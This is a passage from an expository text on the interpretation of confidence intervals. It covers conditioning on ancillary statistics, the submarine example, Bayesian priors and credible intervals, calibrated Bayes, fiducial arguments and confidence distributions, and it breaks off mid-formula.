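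One 50 per cent confidence procedure is to report the interval between the two bubbles. Each bubble has an even chance of being to the left of the hatch, so both are to its left with probability 1/4 and both to its right with probability 1/4. In the remaining half of cases the bubbles are on opposite sides of the hatch, and the interval contains it.

Let d be the distance between the bubbles. Its distribution depends on the submarine's length but not its position, so d is ancillary. To find the conditional coverage, we hold d fixed. The left-hand bubble can be no further left than θ − 5. It can be no further right than θ + 5 − d, because the right-hand bubble can be no further right than θ + 5. The left-hand bubble is equally likely to be anywhere in this range of 10 − d metres.

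The stretch contains the hatch if the left-hand bubble is at or to the left of θ but no more than d metres away, which is a range of d metres. If d is less than 5, all of that range is possible, and the probability is

d / (10 − d).

If d is 5 or more, every possible position of the left-hand bubble puts the hatch between the two, and the probability is 1.

| Distance between bubbles | Range of possible hatch positions | Conditional coverage of the stretch between them |
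|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9.5 m | 5% |
| 1 m | 9 m | 11% |
| 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 33% |
| 4 m | 6 m | 67% |
| 5 m or more | 5 m or less | 100% |

The middle column also helps explain the formula. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles, which leaves 10 − d metres of possible positions. When d is below 5, the interval takes up d of those metres. Lee simulated the case of d = 2.5 and also got about 33 per cent.

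These figures still average to one half. The density of d is (10 − d)/50 for distances between 0 and 10 metres, so small distances are more common than large ones. For distances below 5, multiplying the coverage by the density gives

d / (10 − d) × (10 − d) / 50 = d / 50,

and adding this up from 0 to 5 gives 1/4. Distances of 5 or more have a total probability of 1/4 and certain coverage, so they contribute another 1/4. The sum is 1/2.

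A reader who takes a narrow interval to mean a precise estimate will be misled here. Two bubbles half a metre apart could have come from almost anywhere on the submarine, so they barely help locate the hatch, yet the interval is only half a metre wide and misses the hatch 19 times in 20. Two bubbles 9 metres apart must have come from near the ends, so they locate the hatch to within a metre, but the interval is 9 metres wide and mostly covers places where the hatch cannot be.

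Neyman's preference for procedures that rarely contain false values does not solve this problem. The best 50 per cent procedure by that standard uses the stretch between the bubbles when d is below 5, and narrows it to the possible hatch positions when d is larger. Morey and colleagues point out that this procedure gives the interval from 1 to 1.5 for two very different samples. If the bubbles were at 1 and 1.5, the hatch could be anywhere between −3.5 and 6, and the conditional coverage is 5 per cent. If they were at −3.5 and 6, the hatch must be in the interval.

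Conditioning on d leads to a better procedure, which Welch had already proposed. Given d, the midpoint of the bubbles is uniformly distributed over a range of 10 − d metres centred on the hatch. So it falls within (10 − d)/4 metres of the hatch with probability 1/2, and the interval

midpoint ± (10 − d)/4

has 50 per cent coverage at every d. It is 4.75 metres wide when the bubbles are half a metre apart and half a metre wide when they are 9 metres apart, as one would want. Morey and colleagues recommend the same interval on Bayesian grounds.

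### Reporting a confidence that varies

Another way to use the ancillary statistic is to keep the interval and change the percentage. Kiefer built a general theory of this approach in *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures* (1976). The statistician divides all possible samples into groups before seeing any data, then reports the procedure's coverage within the group that contains the actual sample. If samples are grouped by d, the reported coverage for the stretch between the bubbles would be 11 per cent at 1 metre and 100 per cent at 6. Kiefer wanted the figure to vary a good deal, so that it would reflect how clear-cut the result was, while remaining a frequency. Brown, in *A Contribution to Kiefer's Theory of Conditional Confidence Procedures* (1978), studied such reports as guarantees that the conditional probability of a correct decision is at least the figure quoted.

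The groups have to be fixed in advance, as Berger and Wolpert explain, or a researcher could report whichever figure is higher, the conditional or the overall one. Suppose the rescuers report 100 per cent whenever the bubbles are at least 5 metres apart and the overall 50 per cent otherwise. Their claims average 62.5 per cent, but their intervals contain the hatch only half the time, and only a third of the time when they report 50 per cent.

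The same precaution makes the t interval's relevant subset somewhat less troubling. The result in that example holds for any reference point named beforehand, not only zero. But after seeing the data, a researcher could always name a point close enough to the midpoint of the two measurements to put the sample in the favoured subset. Every 50 per cent interval would then be given two-thirds confidence, although only half of them contain the mean.

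Berger argues that conditional reports are fully frequentist. He attributes to Neyman the principle that, over repeated use, the average actual error should not exceed the average reported error. A report that varies from sample to sample can satisfy this principle as well as a constant one.

He gives the example of two observations, each equal to θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. If they differ, θ must be their average. If they agree, one guesses that θ is one less than their common value. This procedure is right 75 per cent of the time overall, but it is always right when the observations differ and right half the time when they agree. Reporting 100 or 50 per cent, depending on the sample, also averages 75 per cent and gives the reader far more information.

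Berger and Wolpert apply the same approach to a choice between two hypotheses, θ = −1 and θ = 1, on the basis of one normal observation x with standard deviation 0.5. The natural rule picks the hypothesis nearer to x, and it errs 2.3 per cent of the time. That figure is the same whether x is 0.01, which hardly favours either hypothesis, or 1, which is four standard deviations from −1. If one instead counts only observations at the same distance from 0, which is ancillary here, the error rate becomes

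1 / (1 + e^(8|x|)).

At a distance of 0.1 it is 31 per cent, at 0.5 about 1.8 per cent, and at 1 about 0.03 per cent.

A Bayesian who gave the two hypotheses equal prior probability would assign exactly these numbers to the chance of having picked the wrong one. Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994) proved more generally, in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test*, that for any test between two fully specified hypotheses, the samples can be grouped so that the conditional error rates equal the Bayesian posterior probabilities of error. Berger later recommended forming the groups from p-values. A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as unfavourable to it as the one observed. Berger hoped that one report could then include Fisher's measure of evidence, Neyman's error rates and the Bayesian's probabilities.

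### Too many ancillaries, or none

All this assumes that we know what to group by. Cox's 1958 definition groups by the finest ancillary division of the minimal sufficient statistic, and he assumed that, under suitable conditions, only one existed. In 1964 Debabrata Basu showed that there may be several and they can conflict.

An example that goes back to Basu involves drawing one ticket from a box of tickets in four colours, with proportions that depend on an unknown θ between −1 and 1.

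| Colour | Probability |
|---|---|
| Red | (1 − θ)/6 |
| Green | (1 + θ)/6 |
| Blue | (2 − θ)/6 |
| Yellow | (2 + θ)/6 |

Whatever θ is, the ticket is red or green with probability 2/6 and red or yellow with probability 3/6. So two statistics are ancillary: whether the ticket is in {red, green} or {blue, yellow}, and whether it is in {red, yellow} or {green, blue}.

Suppose the ticket is red, and a researcher wants to know how surprising that would be if θ were 0. Among red and green tickets, red has probability 1/2. Among red and yellow tickets, it has probability 1/3. Both calculations follow the advice to count only cases that resemble the observed one in respects that reveal nothing about θ. Applying both restrictions at once doesn't help, because only red is in both pairs, so its probability becomes 1.

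Cox later proposed choosing the ancillary that most sharply separates informative samples from uninformative ones. In this example, when θ is near 0, a ticket known to be red or green carries four times as much information about θ as one known to be blue or yellow, while red-or-yellow and green-or-blue tickets carry equal amounts. So one would group by the first division. This tie-breaker is sensible and fits the purpose of conditioning, which was to take account of precision, but it is an extra principle that was not part of Fisher's account. According to Casella, however, Basu held that the ancillary argument can lead to a "totally unacceptable" reference set, and he ended up as a Bayesian.

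Other problems have no exact ancillary. In Welch's problem, the ratio of the sample variances gives no direct information about the difference between the means, but its distribution depends on the ratio of the true variances, which is also unknown. Cox tried to extend the definition to cover such cases. If two counts come from processes with unknown average rates, and the question is the ratio of those rates, he would treat the total count as given. The distribution of the total depends on the unknown rates, but any total could have arisen as easily under one ratio as under another, so it does not help to tell ratios apart.

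Kiefer and Brown went further and allowed any grouping, ancillary or not. This solves the problem of having no ancillary grouping but leaves even more groupings to choose from. Berger concedes that the usual frequentist criteria did not seem to single one out, and as late as 1993 Lehmann called the choice of the relevant frame of reference the most difficult issue facing a combined theory of testing. The 1994 result settles the choice for two fully specified hypotheses, but only by using the grouping that reproduces the Bayesian answer. A frequentist may welcome the agreement and still wonder why someone who has no use for the Bayesian answer should choose that grouping.

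### Where conditioning stops

If it is better to count only samples that resemble the observed one, it seems better still to count only those that resemble it more closely. In the limit, only the observed sample is left, and the coverage is again 0 or 1, without our knowing which.

Cox's rule stops short of this because it conditions only on features that do not help to tell values of θ apart. Once the instrument is known, the reading is the evidence about θ. Cox notes that no set of readings has the same probability for every θ, so there is nothing further to hold fixed. In the submarine example, one holds d fixed and lets the midpoint vary because the midpoint locates the hatch. Fixing the midpoint too would remove the variation that produces the error rate.

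Lee similarly proposes replacing the stated level with a conditional one only if the conditional coverage is the same for every value of θ, because otherwise there is no single figure to report. This condition holds for the distance between the bubbles, but not for the subset of t intervals with midpoints near zero, where coverage is two thirds if the true mean is 0 and approaches 1 as the mean moves away from 0.

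Berger and Wolpert argue that anyone who accepts Cox's conditioning must go further. From his example of a coin that chooses the experiment, they take only the premise that the experiment not performed is irrelevant. They add a premise most frequentists accept, that inferences should depend on the data only through a sufficient statistic. From these they derive the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence about θ lies in the likelihood of the data actually observed. Coverage probabilities, conditional or not, depend on samples that did not occur, so under this principle they cannot measure evidence. Frequentists have disputed the proof, and those who accept Cox's example but still quote coverage rates are consistent only if it fails.

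## The Bayesian view: a probability for this interval needs a prior

If we count only repetitions that resemble the observed sample, and keep requiring a closer resemblance, in the limit only that sample is left and there are no repetitions to count. Bayesians hold that sample fixed and work from the posterior distribution, in which the parameter varies.

Their main argument is that the success rate of the procedure is not what researchers want to know. Someone who has computed an interval from 48.08 to 55.92 wants to know how probable it is that the mean lies between those two numbers. Morey and colleagues trace this objection to the discussion of Neyman's first paper on the subject, in 1934, where Arthur Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Bowley thought the researcher knew only that either the parameter was within the limits or something improbable had happened.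 Weighing these two possibilities requires a judgement about how likely the parameter's possible values were to begin with, which Neyman had designed his theory to avoid.

A medical test shows why the prior matters. Suppose a test is right for 95 per cent of people who have a disease and 95 per cent of people who don't, and that 100 of the 10,000 people tested have it. The test is positive for 95 of them, but also for 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 16 per cent of those with a positive result are ill. The test is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not a person is ill, just as a 95 per cent confidence procedure succeeds at that rate whatever the true value is. A patient with a positive result cannot work out from that rate how likely she is to be ill without also knowing how common the disease is.

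Some questions are about a range fixed in advance, not an interval computed from the data. Morey and colleagues give the example of Florida, where the law forbade executing a prisoner whose true IQ was below 70. A court that has a test score, measured with error, needs to know the probability that the true IQ is below 70. That range is the same whatever the score, so it contains the true value either always or never, and it has no confidence level between 0 and 1. A posterior gives a probability for this range or any other, and the probabilities are consistent with one another.

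Bayesians also argue from consistency more generally. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) summarises axioms for rational choice, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Anyone who accepts the axioms must have degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability, and must revise those beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A related argument is that a bettor can exploit people whose beliefs break those rules.

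### One measurement, two intervals

A laboratory measures an unknown quantity θ once and gets x. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is x ± 1.96. The staff's prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so before measuring they were about 95 per cent sure that θ was between −2 and 2.

With a normal prior and normal errors, the posterior is also normal. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the measurement, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Here both variances are 1, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and x, at x/2. The inverse variances add up to 2, so the posterior variance is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.707. The 95 per cent credible interval is therefore

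x/2 ± 1.96 × 0.707 = x/2 ± 1.386.

The staff can now work out the probability that the confidence interval contains θ. If x is 4, the confidence interval runs from 2.04 to 5.96. The posterior is centred at 2, just below the lower endpoint, so slightly more than half of the posterior probability lies outside the interval.

| Measurement x | Confidence interval | Credible interval | Posterior probability that the confidence interval contains θ |
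|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −1.39 to 1.39 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.04 to 3.96 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 91% |
| 4 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 0.61 to 3.39 | 48% |

A frequentist would instead ask how often the credible interval contains θ for a particular value of θ. If θ is 4, the measurement x will usually be near 4 and the centre of the credible interval near 2. The interval contains 4 only if x is at least 5.23, which happens 11 per cent of the time.

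| True value θ | Coverage of the confidence interval | Coverage of the credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 78% |
| 4 | 95% | 11% |

Both intervals can be "95 per cent" intervals because their guarantees apply to different groups of measurements. Suppose a million laboratories each have their own θ, drawn from the prior, and each make one measurement, x. The confidence interval contains θ in 95 per cent of the laboratories that share any given θ, while the credible interval contains θ in 95 per cent of those that share any given x. Over all million laboratories, each interval is right 95 per cent of the time.

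The low figures in the tables are consistent with these averages because they come from rare cases. Only about one laboratory in 200 gets a measurement at least 4 away from 0, and only about 6 in 100,000 have a θ that far from 0.

The strongest point in the Bayesians' favour is that the staff know x but not θ, so they can tell which group their laboratory belongs to only if the laboratories are grouped by x. The frequentist can answer that the probability calculated for such a group is only as good as the prior. If the laboratories' values of θ have a standard deviation of 3 but the staff use a prior with a standard deviation of 1, the credible interval contains θ in only 62 per cent of laboratories, while the confidence interval still contains it in 95 per cent. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) states the general rule that a procedure with the right coverage at every parameter value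 also has the right average coverage under any distribution of those values.

### What a flat prior allows

A flat prior gives every value of θ the same weight. With this prior, the posterior for θ has mean x and standard deviation 1, so the credible interval is x ± 1.96, the same as the confidence interval. A vague prior gives nearly the same interval. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the credible interval is 0.99x ± 1.95.

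So a researcher whose earlier information is weak compared with the data may give the computed interval a probability of about 95 per cent. This covers much ordinary work, including the test scores from 25 pupils if little was known about the regional mean. Walley (2002) points out in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle* that this probability agrees with the confidence level only if the researcher also fixed the sample size in advance.

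Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician at Columbia University, wrote in *How to interpret confidence intervals?* that a 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value only with a flat prior. His favourite illustration, from a post welcoming a draft by Morey and colleagues, is an imaginary study of a small health effect that estimates an odds ratio of 3.0, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 8.2. (The odds ratio compares the odds of illness in people with and without some exposure, and 1 means no difference.) Gelman accepts this as a confidence interval, but a flat prior would make the true ratio as likely to be above 3 as below it, when real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2.

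Modest prior information changes the answer considerably. Researchers usually calculate such intervals on the logarithm of the odds ratio, where the errors are roughly normal. If earlier studies suggest a prior centred on no effect, with 95 per cent of its probability between odds ratios of about 0.4 and 2.7, the posterior median is about 1.7 and the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.85 to 3.4. The probability of a ratio above 3 falls from 50 per cent to 6 per cent.

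A flat prior isn't neutral either. A prior that is flat for the logarithm of the odds ratio is not flat for the ratio itself, so it can't represent "no information" on both scales. A prior flat for the ratio would have given a credible interval from about 1.4 to 10.7. A flat prior over the whole number line also isn't a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite.

### Three fallacies

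In a 2016 article, Morey and colleagues named three mistakes about confidence intervals and argued that much of the advocacy for them rests on a "folk theory" that credits them with properties only credible intervals have.

The *fundamental confidence fallacy* is to conclude that a particular interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value because the procedure that produced it captures the true value 95 per cent of the time. "The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals" illustrates the problem with a lost submarine. When its two bubbles surface half a metre apart, three valid 50 per cent procedures for locating the hatch give intervals 0.5, 2.9 and 4.75 metres wide, all with the same centre. If each interval had a 50 per cent probability of containing the hatch, the probability that the hatch was inside the widest interval but outside the narrowest would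 be zero. We would also always have to give the narrowest interval a 50 per cent probability, although always choosing the narrowest tends to succeed less than half the time.

The *precision fallacy* is to treat the width of an interval as a measure of how precisely the data locate the parameter. Morey and colleagues imagine a professor and a student who randomly split 50 participants into two halves and analyse one each. The student gets 52 ± 2 and the professor 53 ± 4. The student wants to give her estimate more weight because her interval is narrower. A four-to-one weighting would give 52.2, but the mean of all 50 participants is 52.5, the equally weighted average of the two estimates. Random halves would very rarely differ this much in width, but weighting by any difference would be the same mistake, because the difference reflects only the luck of the split.

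They found a more troubling case in a method psychologists use to calculate a confidence interval for the share of an outcome's variation that group membership accounts for. Their example has three groups of ten people, whose averages differ less than they usually would by chance alone. The 68 per cent interval for the share runs from 0 to 0.01, which looks like a very precise finding of almost no effect. If the averages were very slightly closer together, the interval would be empty. The credible interval from conventional priors is much wider, as one would expect with only 30 people. James Steiger, who proposed the method, warned that the width could be a poor guide to precision when an endpoint is at 0, which happens for a 95 per cent interval whenever the p-value is above 0.025.

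The *likelihood fallacy* is to assume that values inside the interval are more plausible than those outside. The half-metre interval between the bubbles leaves out 95 per cent of the possible hatch positions, and the likelihood is the same at those positions as at the ones inside it.

Morey and colleagues concluded that confidence intervals should not be interpreted unless some other theory justifies the interpretation. They advised researchers to report credible intervals along with the prior, and to avoid any confidence procedure whose Bayesian properties nobody has studied. They thought the agreement between the two kinds of interval in simple cases was "no defense at all". Someone who picks a confidence procedure because it has a Bayesian interpretation might as well use Bayesian methods throughout.

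### Replies to the three fallacies

A reader of Gelman's post objected that no sane person would use the submarine intervals. Morey answered that this was the point, since the definition of a confidence interval allows them and so cannot by itself make an interval sensible. The same reader said that judging the uncertainty of a measurement already made was an "off-label" use of confidence intervals. Gelman replied that he had never seen applied researchers use them for anything else, and compared the complaint to "calling intoxication an off-label use of vodka". A more technical objection was that confidence intervals agree with Bayesian intervals well beyond normal data, because many good estimators are themselves approximately normal. This is true, and it means the fallacies do harm much less often, but it does not help the group-variation method or the odds ratio of 3.0.

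The blog post *Statistics Wars and Submarines* defended confidence intervals more directly. It objected that the example has only two observations, an unusual distribution and a 50 per cent level that no rescuer would accept, and that every statistician on board would drop the line in the same place anyway. Its main argument was that a long-run success rate is a reasonable guide to a single case when there is no other relevant information. The post wrongly attributed this view to Neyman, who explicitly denied that the success rate is the probability that the realised interval contains the true value. Others do defend the view, but the condition about other information matters a great deal. In the submarine example, the distance between the bubbles is relevant information, and in Gelman's example, so is what epidemiologists already know about odds ratios.

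The post also compared the 95 per cent to a positive result from a pregnancy test that gives a false positive only 0.01 per cent of the time. This comparison supports the case for a prior, because if one in 10,000 of the women tested were pregnant, about half of the positive results would be false. The long-run rate seems enough to judge a result because women who take pregnancy tests are pregnant far more often than that.

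A 2017 commentary on Morey and colleagues partly supported them, but suggested that the distinction may not matter in practice to people who use uninformative priors and treat an interval simply as a range of values. That is a fair description when the prior is flat.

### Neyman's objections to priors

All of this assumes there is a prior to use. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman called the solution by Bayes' theorem theoretically perfect but applicable only in quite exceptional cases. He argued that parameters are generally unknown constants and only very rarely random variables, and in his theory a prior probability law has no meaning for a constant. Even when a parameter is random, he added, its probability law is usually unknown.

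He also rejected the practice of substituting a constant for an unknown prior. He wrote that if one repeated the experiment many times and picked out the repetitions that gave the same data, nothing would guarantee that the parameter fell inside the calculated limits with the calculated frequency. The laboratories with the wrong prior are an example.

Forty years later, Neyman was less severe. The government in one of his examples needs a single farm average, which is a fixed number, but the clinic in another can treat its many patients' true blood sugar levels as values of a random variable. If the clinic knew their distribution, it could use Bayes' theorem to estimate each level more precisely. But it sees only measurements, not the true levels.

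Bayesians answer the objection that the parameter is a constant by saying that a prior describes what somebody knows, so the parameter does not have to vary. Neyman had conceded that Jeffreys's theory, which uses probability in this way, was legitimate. The disagreement is therefore about which sense of probability to use, and no calculation will settle it.

The objection that priors are unknown is harder to answer. Bayesians have several replies, one of which is that we often know more than a flat prior reflects. A commenter on Gelman's post who worked in psychology and psychiatry said that replicable differences between groups in those fields were usually between 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations. Experts on depression would disagree about an exact prior, but most would accept one that gave a very low probability to an effect two or three times as large as that of any current treatment.

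The clinic can estimate its prior from its patients' results using empirical Bayes, a method developed by Herbert Robbins that Neyman called "brilliant". Suppose the measurement error has a variance of 1 and the results vary from patient to patient with a variance of 5. The extra variance of 4 must come from differences in the patients' true levels. If those levels are normally distributed, the clinic now has its prior, and each patient's interval extends 1.75 on either side instead of 1.96, with 95 per cent coverage on average over the patients. Estimating the shape of the distribution as well takes more work. The method doesn't help the government, which has only one average to estimate.

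Walley uses a very large set of priors and reports only ranges that have at least 95 per cent posterior probability under every one of them. If the set is large enough, these ranges also have at least 95 per cent coverage at every parameter value. However, the ranges are wide, and tests based on them have relatively little power to detect real effects.

### Priors chosen for their coverage

Other Bayesians choose a prior so that the credible intervals have good coverage. Statisticians call this a matching prior. Let q(X) be the point below which the posterior puts 95 per cent of its probability. The prior matches if

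P( θ ≤ q(X) | θ ) = 0.95 + a small error

for every θ, with an error that shrinks quickly as the number of observations, n, grows. Ghosh's review *Objective Priors* (2011) calls the match first-order if the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a normal mean with a known standard deviation, the flat prior matches with no error at all. In other models with a single unknown parameter, the only first-order matching prior is the one Jeffreys proposed, which is proportional to the square root of the information an observation carries about each parameter value.

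For large samples, the choice of prior hardly matters. John Hartigan showed that the coverage of credible intervals that leave equal probability in each tail differs from the stated level by order 1/n for essentially any prior that rules out no value. Berger (2022) calls this result astonishing in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*. The laboratory's prior illustrates it if the staff average several measurements.

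| Number of measurements | Coverage of the credible interval if θ is 2 | Coverage if θ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 91.9% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 93.3% |

Exact matching is much rarer. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) notes that it is limited to location models, in which the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data along the line. In mixture models, which combine several distributions, every prior that matches to second order depends on the data, so it cannot be anyone's opinion from before the data arrived. Walley remarks that Jeffreys's way of choosing a prior violates both the likelihood principle and the frequentist principles, so it may not satisfy strict adherents of either school.

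Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, show how closely a Bayesian interval's probability can match its coverage with a moderate sample. They take 50 trials with an unknown success probability θ and use Jeffreys's prior, extending the interval to 0 when there are no successes and to 1 when there are no failures. Coverage reaches 100 per cent at the extremes of θ and falls to a minimum of 88.4 per cent when θ is 0.049 or 0.951, so a textbook frequentist would call it an 88.4 per cent procedure.

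Bayarri and Berger disagree, because in practice nobody meets the same θ repeatedly. They average the coverage over values of θ near each point, and the result is close to 95 per cent everywhere. They are using Neyman's idea of a thousand different problems to defend a Bayesian interval. The defence is weaker for someone who studies rare side effects, because the values of θ there might often be near 0.049. Bayarri and Berger reply that sample sizes also vary from study to study, which evens out the coverage further.

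### Bayesian in principle, calibrated in practice

Coverage can also serve as a check on a prior chosen for other reasons. Donald Rubin recommended in 1984 that people who apply statistics to real problems work as Bayesians "in principle" but stay "calibrated to the real world in practice". In his view, frequency calculations make Bayesian statements scientific, because experience can then show them to be wrong. He explains in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014) that a perfectly correct model would need no such check, but nobody has one. Roderick Little took up the idea in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011). He does all the inference by Bayes' theorem under a model, but wants a model whose 95 per cent credible intervals would cover the true value about 95 per cent of the time in repeated samples. He argues that a strict Bayesian who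 refuses to do frequency calculations has no built-in protection against a bad model.

Berger imagines a computer program that helps users state their priors and then reports credible intervals. If the program reported a probability of 90 per cent on average but its intervals contained the true values only 70 per cent of the time, something would be very wrong, even by Bayesian standards. He thinks this could easily happen, because people tend to state priors that are too narrow.

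The laboratory can check its prior against the measurement, which will usually reveal a large conflict between them but often miss a moderate one. The prior and the measurement error together imply that x has a standard deviation of 1.41, so a measurement more than 2.77 from 0 should occur only 5 per cent of the time. If θ is 4, the staff will get such a measurement 89 per cent of the time and can reconsider the prior before reporting anything. If θ is 2, they will get one only 22 per cent of the time, and will usually report a 95 per cent interval that has only 78 per cent coverage.

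Recent work tends to design Bayesian intervals to have good coverage. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) applies this approach to trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics or schools, to a treatment. It defines the treatment effect independently of the Bayesian model, then sets up the analysis so that its intervals have good coverage even when the model is wrong. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* reports a simulation in which a popular prior gave credible regions with too little coverage under some conditions. It proposes adjusting the regions until they have the stated coverage at every parameter value.

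That remedy gives up some of the reduction in width that the prior provided. The laboratory's credible interval is 2.77 units wide, against 3.92 for the confidence interval, because the staff believed that θ was probably near 0. An interval with 95 per cent coverage at every θ must have an average width of at least 3.33 when θ is 0, however firmly the staff believe that it is 0.

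## Confidence as a probability without a prior

Ronald Fisher wanted a probability for the unknown quantity given the data in hand, as a posterior provides, but he did not believe that any prior could represent ignorance. In 1930 he published a method that used no prior, which he called the fiducial argument. Several modern theories descend from it. For the test scores, they all attach 95 per cent to the interval from 48.08 to 55.92 itself, but they disagree about what justifies this and how far it extends.

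### The fiducial argument

The laboratory in the earlier example measures θ once and gets x, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1. The error, e = x − θ, follows the standard normal distribution whatever θ is. Statisticians call a quantity whose distribution does not depend on the unknown parameter a pivot. The ratio used to construct the test-score interval was also a pivot.

Suppose the measurement x is 4. Then e = 4 − θ, so θ = 4 − e. If e still follows the standard normal distribution, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, even though no prior was used.

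The meaning of probability changes at the word "still". Before the measurement, the distribution of e describes how often errors of each size occur. Afterwards, e is a fixed, unknown number like θ, and the same distribution has to describe our uncertainty about it. Cuzzolin (2026) makes this assumption explicit in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, where the fiducial distribution follows if we "continue to believe" that the pivot has its old distribution, a step Neyman would not take.

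The fiducial step is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about θ, because a reading of 4 could have come with any error. But the laboratory's staff, who were fairly sure beforehand that θ was near 0, would take a reading of 4 as a sign that the error was large, probably about 2. So the fiducial argument doesn't require a prior, but it does require that we lack the kind of knowledge a prior would express.

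Fisher's general recipe starts from a p-value. Youngjo Lee (2025) describes it in *Epistemic Confidence Statement via Extended Likelihood* for a statistic S that contains all the information about θ and has the observed value s. The p-value is the probability of getting s or more, which rises with θ. Fisher treated this function of θ as a cumulative distribution for θ, and its derivative as a density.

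### Confidence distributions

Fisher insisted that fiducial probabilities were probabilities like any others, which is partly why they became controversial. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, keep the calculation but call the result a distribution of confidence, and define it by its coverage. Hjort and Schweder (2017), in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, trace the modern definition to their own work and that of Min-ge Xie and Kesar Singh. A confidence distribution is a function C(θ, y) with two properties:

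- for any data y, it is a cumulative distribution function over the values of θ;
- at the true value of θ, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated samples.

The second property guarantees the coverage. The true value lies between the points where C equals 0.025 and 0.975 in 95 per cent of samples, and the same goes for any other pair of points. For the test scores, with a sample mean of 52 and a standard error of 2,

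C(μ) = Φ( (μ − 52) / 2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives 95 per cent confidence to the interval from 48.08 to 55.92, 68 per cent to the interval from 50 to 54, and 16 per cent to the claim that μ is at most 50. The last figure is also the p-value for testing that claim against the alternative that μ is higher.

The distribution need not have the same shape as the variation in the data. Schweder and Hjort take a lifetime that follows an exponential distribution with an unknown mean ψ. If a lamp burns for t hours, the confidence that the mean is at most ψ is the probability, under that ψ, of a lifetime longer than t:

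C(ψ) = exp(−t / ψ).

For a lamp that lasted 10 hours, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the mean lifetime runs from 3.3 to 195 hours. Before the lamp's lifetime t is observed, the confidence distribution C is random because t is. Afterwards, C is a fixed curve that spreads confidence over the possible means.

Hjort and Schweder apply the method to six small studies of lidocaine, a drug given to heart-attack patients. Combined, the studies give an estimated death rate 1.73 times as high with the drug as without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.02 to 3.03. The confidence that the drug does not raise the death rate is 0.021. They call this figure an epistemic confidence, meaning it describes what we know. *Confidence, likelihood, probability: an invitation*, the opening chapter of their 2016 book, contrasts the probability that a newborn child is a boy, a fact about births, with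 scientists' confidence of more than 95 per cent that human emissions caused most of the warming since 1951.

Tore Schweder claims that confidence is the epistemic probability that empirical science needs. Hjort and Schweder write that, where an optimal confidence distribution exists, it is what "a rational statistician ought to believe" given the model and the data. But coverage alone does not establish this. The 0.84 that Mayo and Spanos call the severity of a claim equals the confidence in it, and they deny that this number is a probability. Christian Robert objected that a confidence distribution is essentially just a nested family of confidence regions. Hjort and Schweder accept that epistemic probability still needs better axioms.

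### A price that the market cannot beat

Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, try to supply the missing reason. They also call confidence epistemic if it applies to the observed interval, but they object that it is unclear which kind of probability Schweder and Hjort mean. Their own test is based on betting.

A Dutch book is a combination of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens. The Bayesian betting argument for the rules of probability relies on Dutch books and requires only that a person's odds be consistent. Someone who offers absurd odds on an event, and matching odds against it, is therefore safe from a Dutch book by a single opponent.

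Pawitan and colleagues add a market of many well-informed players. Suppose a bet that pays 1 dollar if a candidate wins trades at 25 cents in the market, while one person, convinced that the candidate will lose, sells it for 10 cents. Anyone can buy the bet from that person, sell it in the market and keep 15 cents whoever wins. So a price has to match the market's as well as be consistent.

Here the confidence level of an observed interval is the price of a bet that the interval contains the true value. If the sample belongs to a relevant subset, its observable features show that the stated level is too low or too high whatever the true value is. The market will then price the bet at the interval's conditional coverage, and an outsider can profit without risk from anyone who still offers the stated level. In Robert Buehler's older version, two people bet repeatedly without a market, and the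 person offering the stated level loses only in the long run. Under the market definition, confidence is therefore epistemic if there are no relevant subsets.

In their example, two independent draws are each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is a whole number. The interval runs from the smaller draw to the larger. It misses θ only if both draws are θ − 1 or both are θ + 1. These are two of the nine equally likely outcomes, so the coverage is 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

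| Difference between the draws | Share of samples | Coverage in those samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1 |

If the draws are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so the interval is certain to contain it. The market price of a bet on the interval is then a full dollar, and anyone who sells one for 7/9 of a dollar undercharges by 2/9. If both draws are 3, the interval is the single point 3, and θ could equally well be 2, 3 or 4. The market price is then 1/3, and anyone who pays 7/9 overpays by 4/9.

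To get the right figure in general, Pawitan and colleagues construct what they call the full confidence density. They start from a single statistic T, observed to equal t, and differentiate its p-value to get a confidence density, as Fisher did:

c(θ; t) = the derivative with respect to θ of P( T ≥ t | θ ).

Dividing this by the likelihood of θ based on t alone gives an "implied prior", c₀(θ), the prior that would have turned that likelihood into that density. The full confidence density is then proportional to the implied prior times the likelihood based on all the data y:

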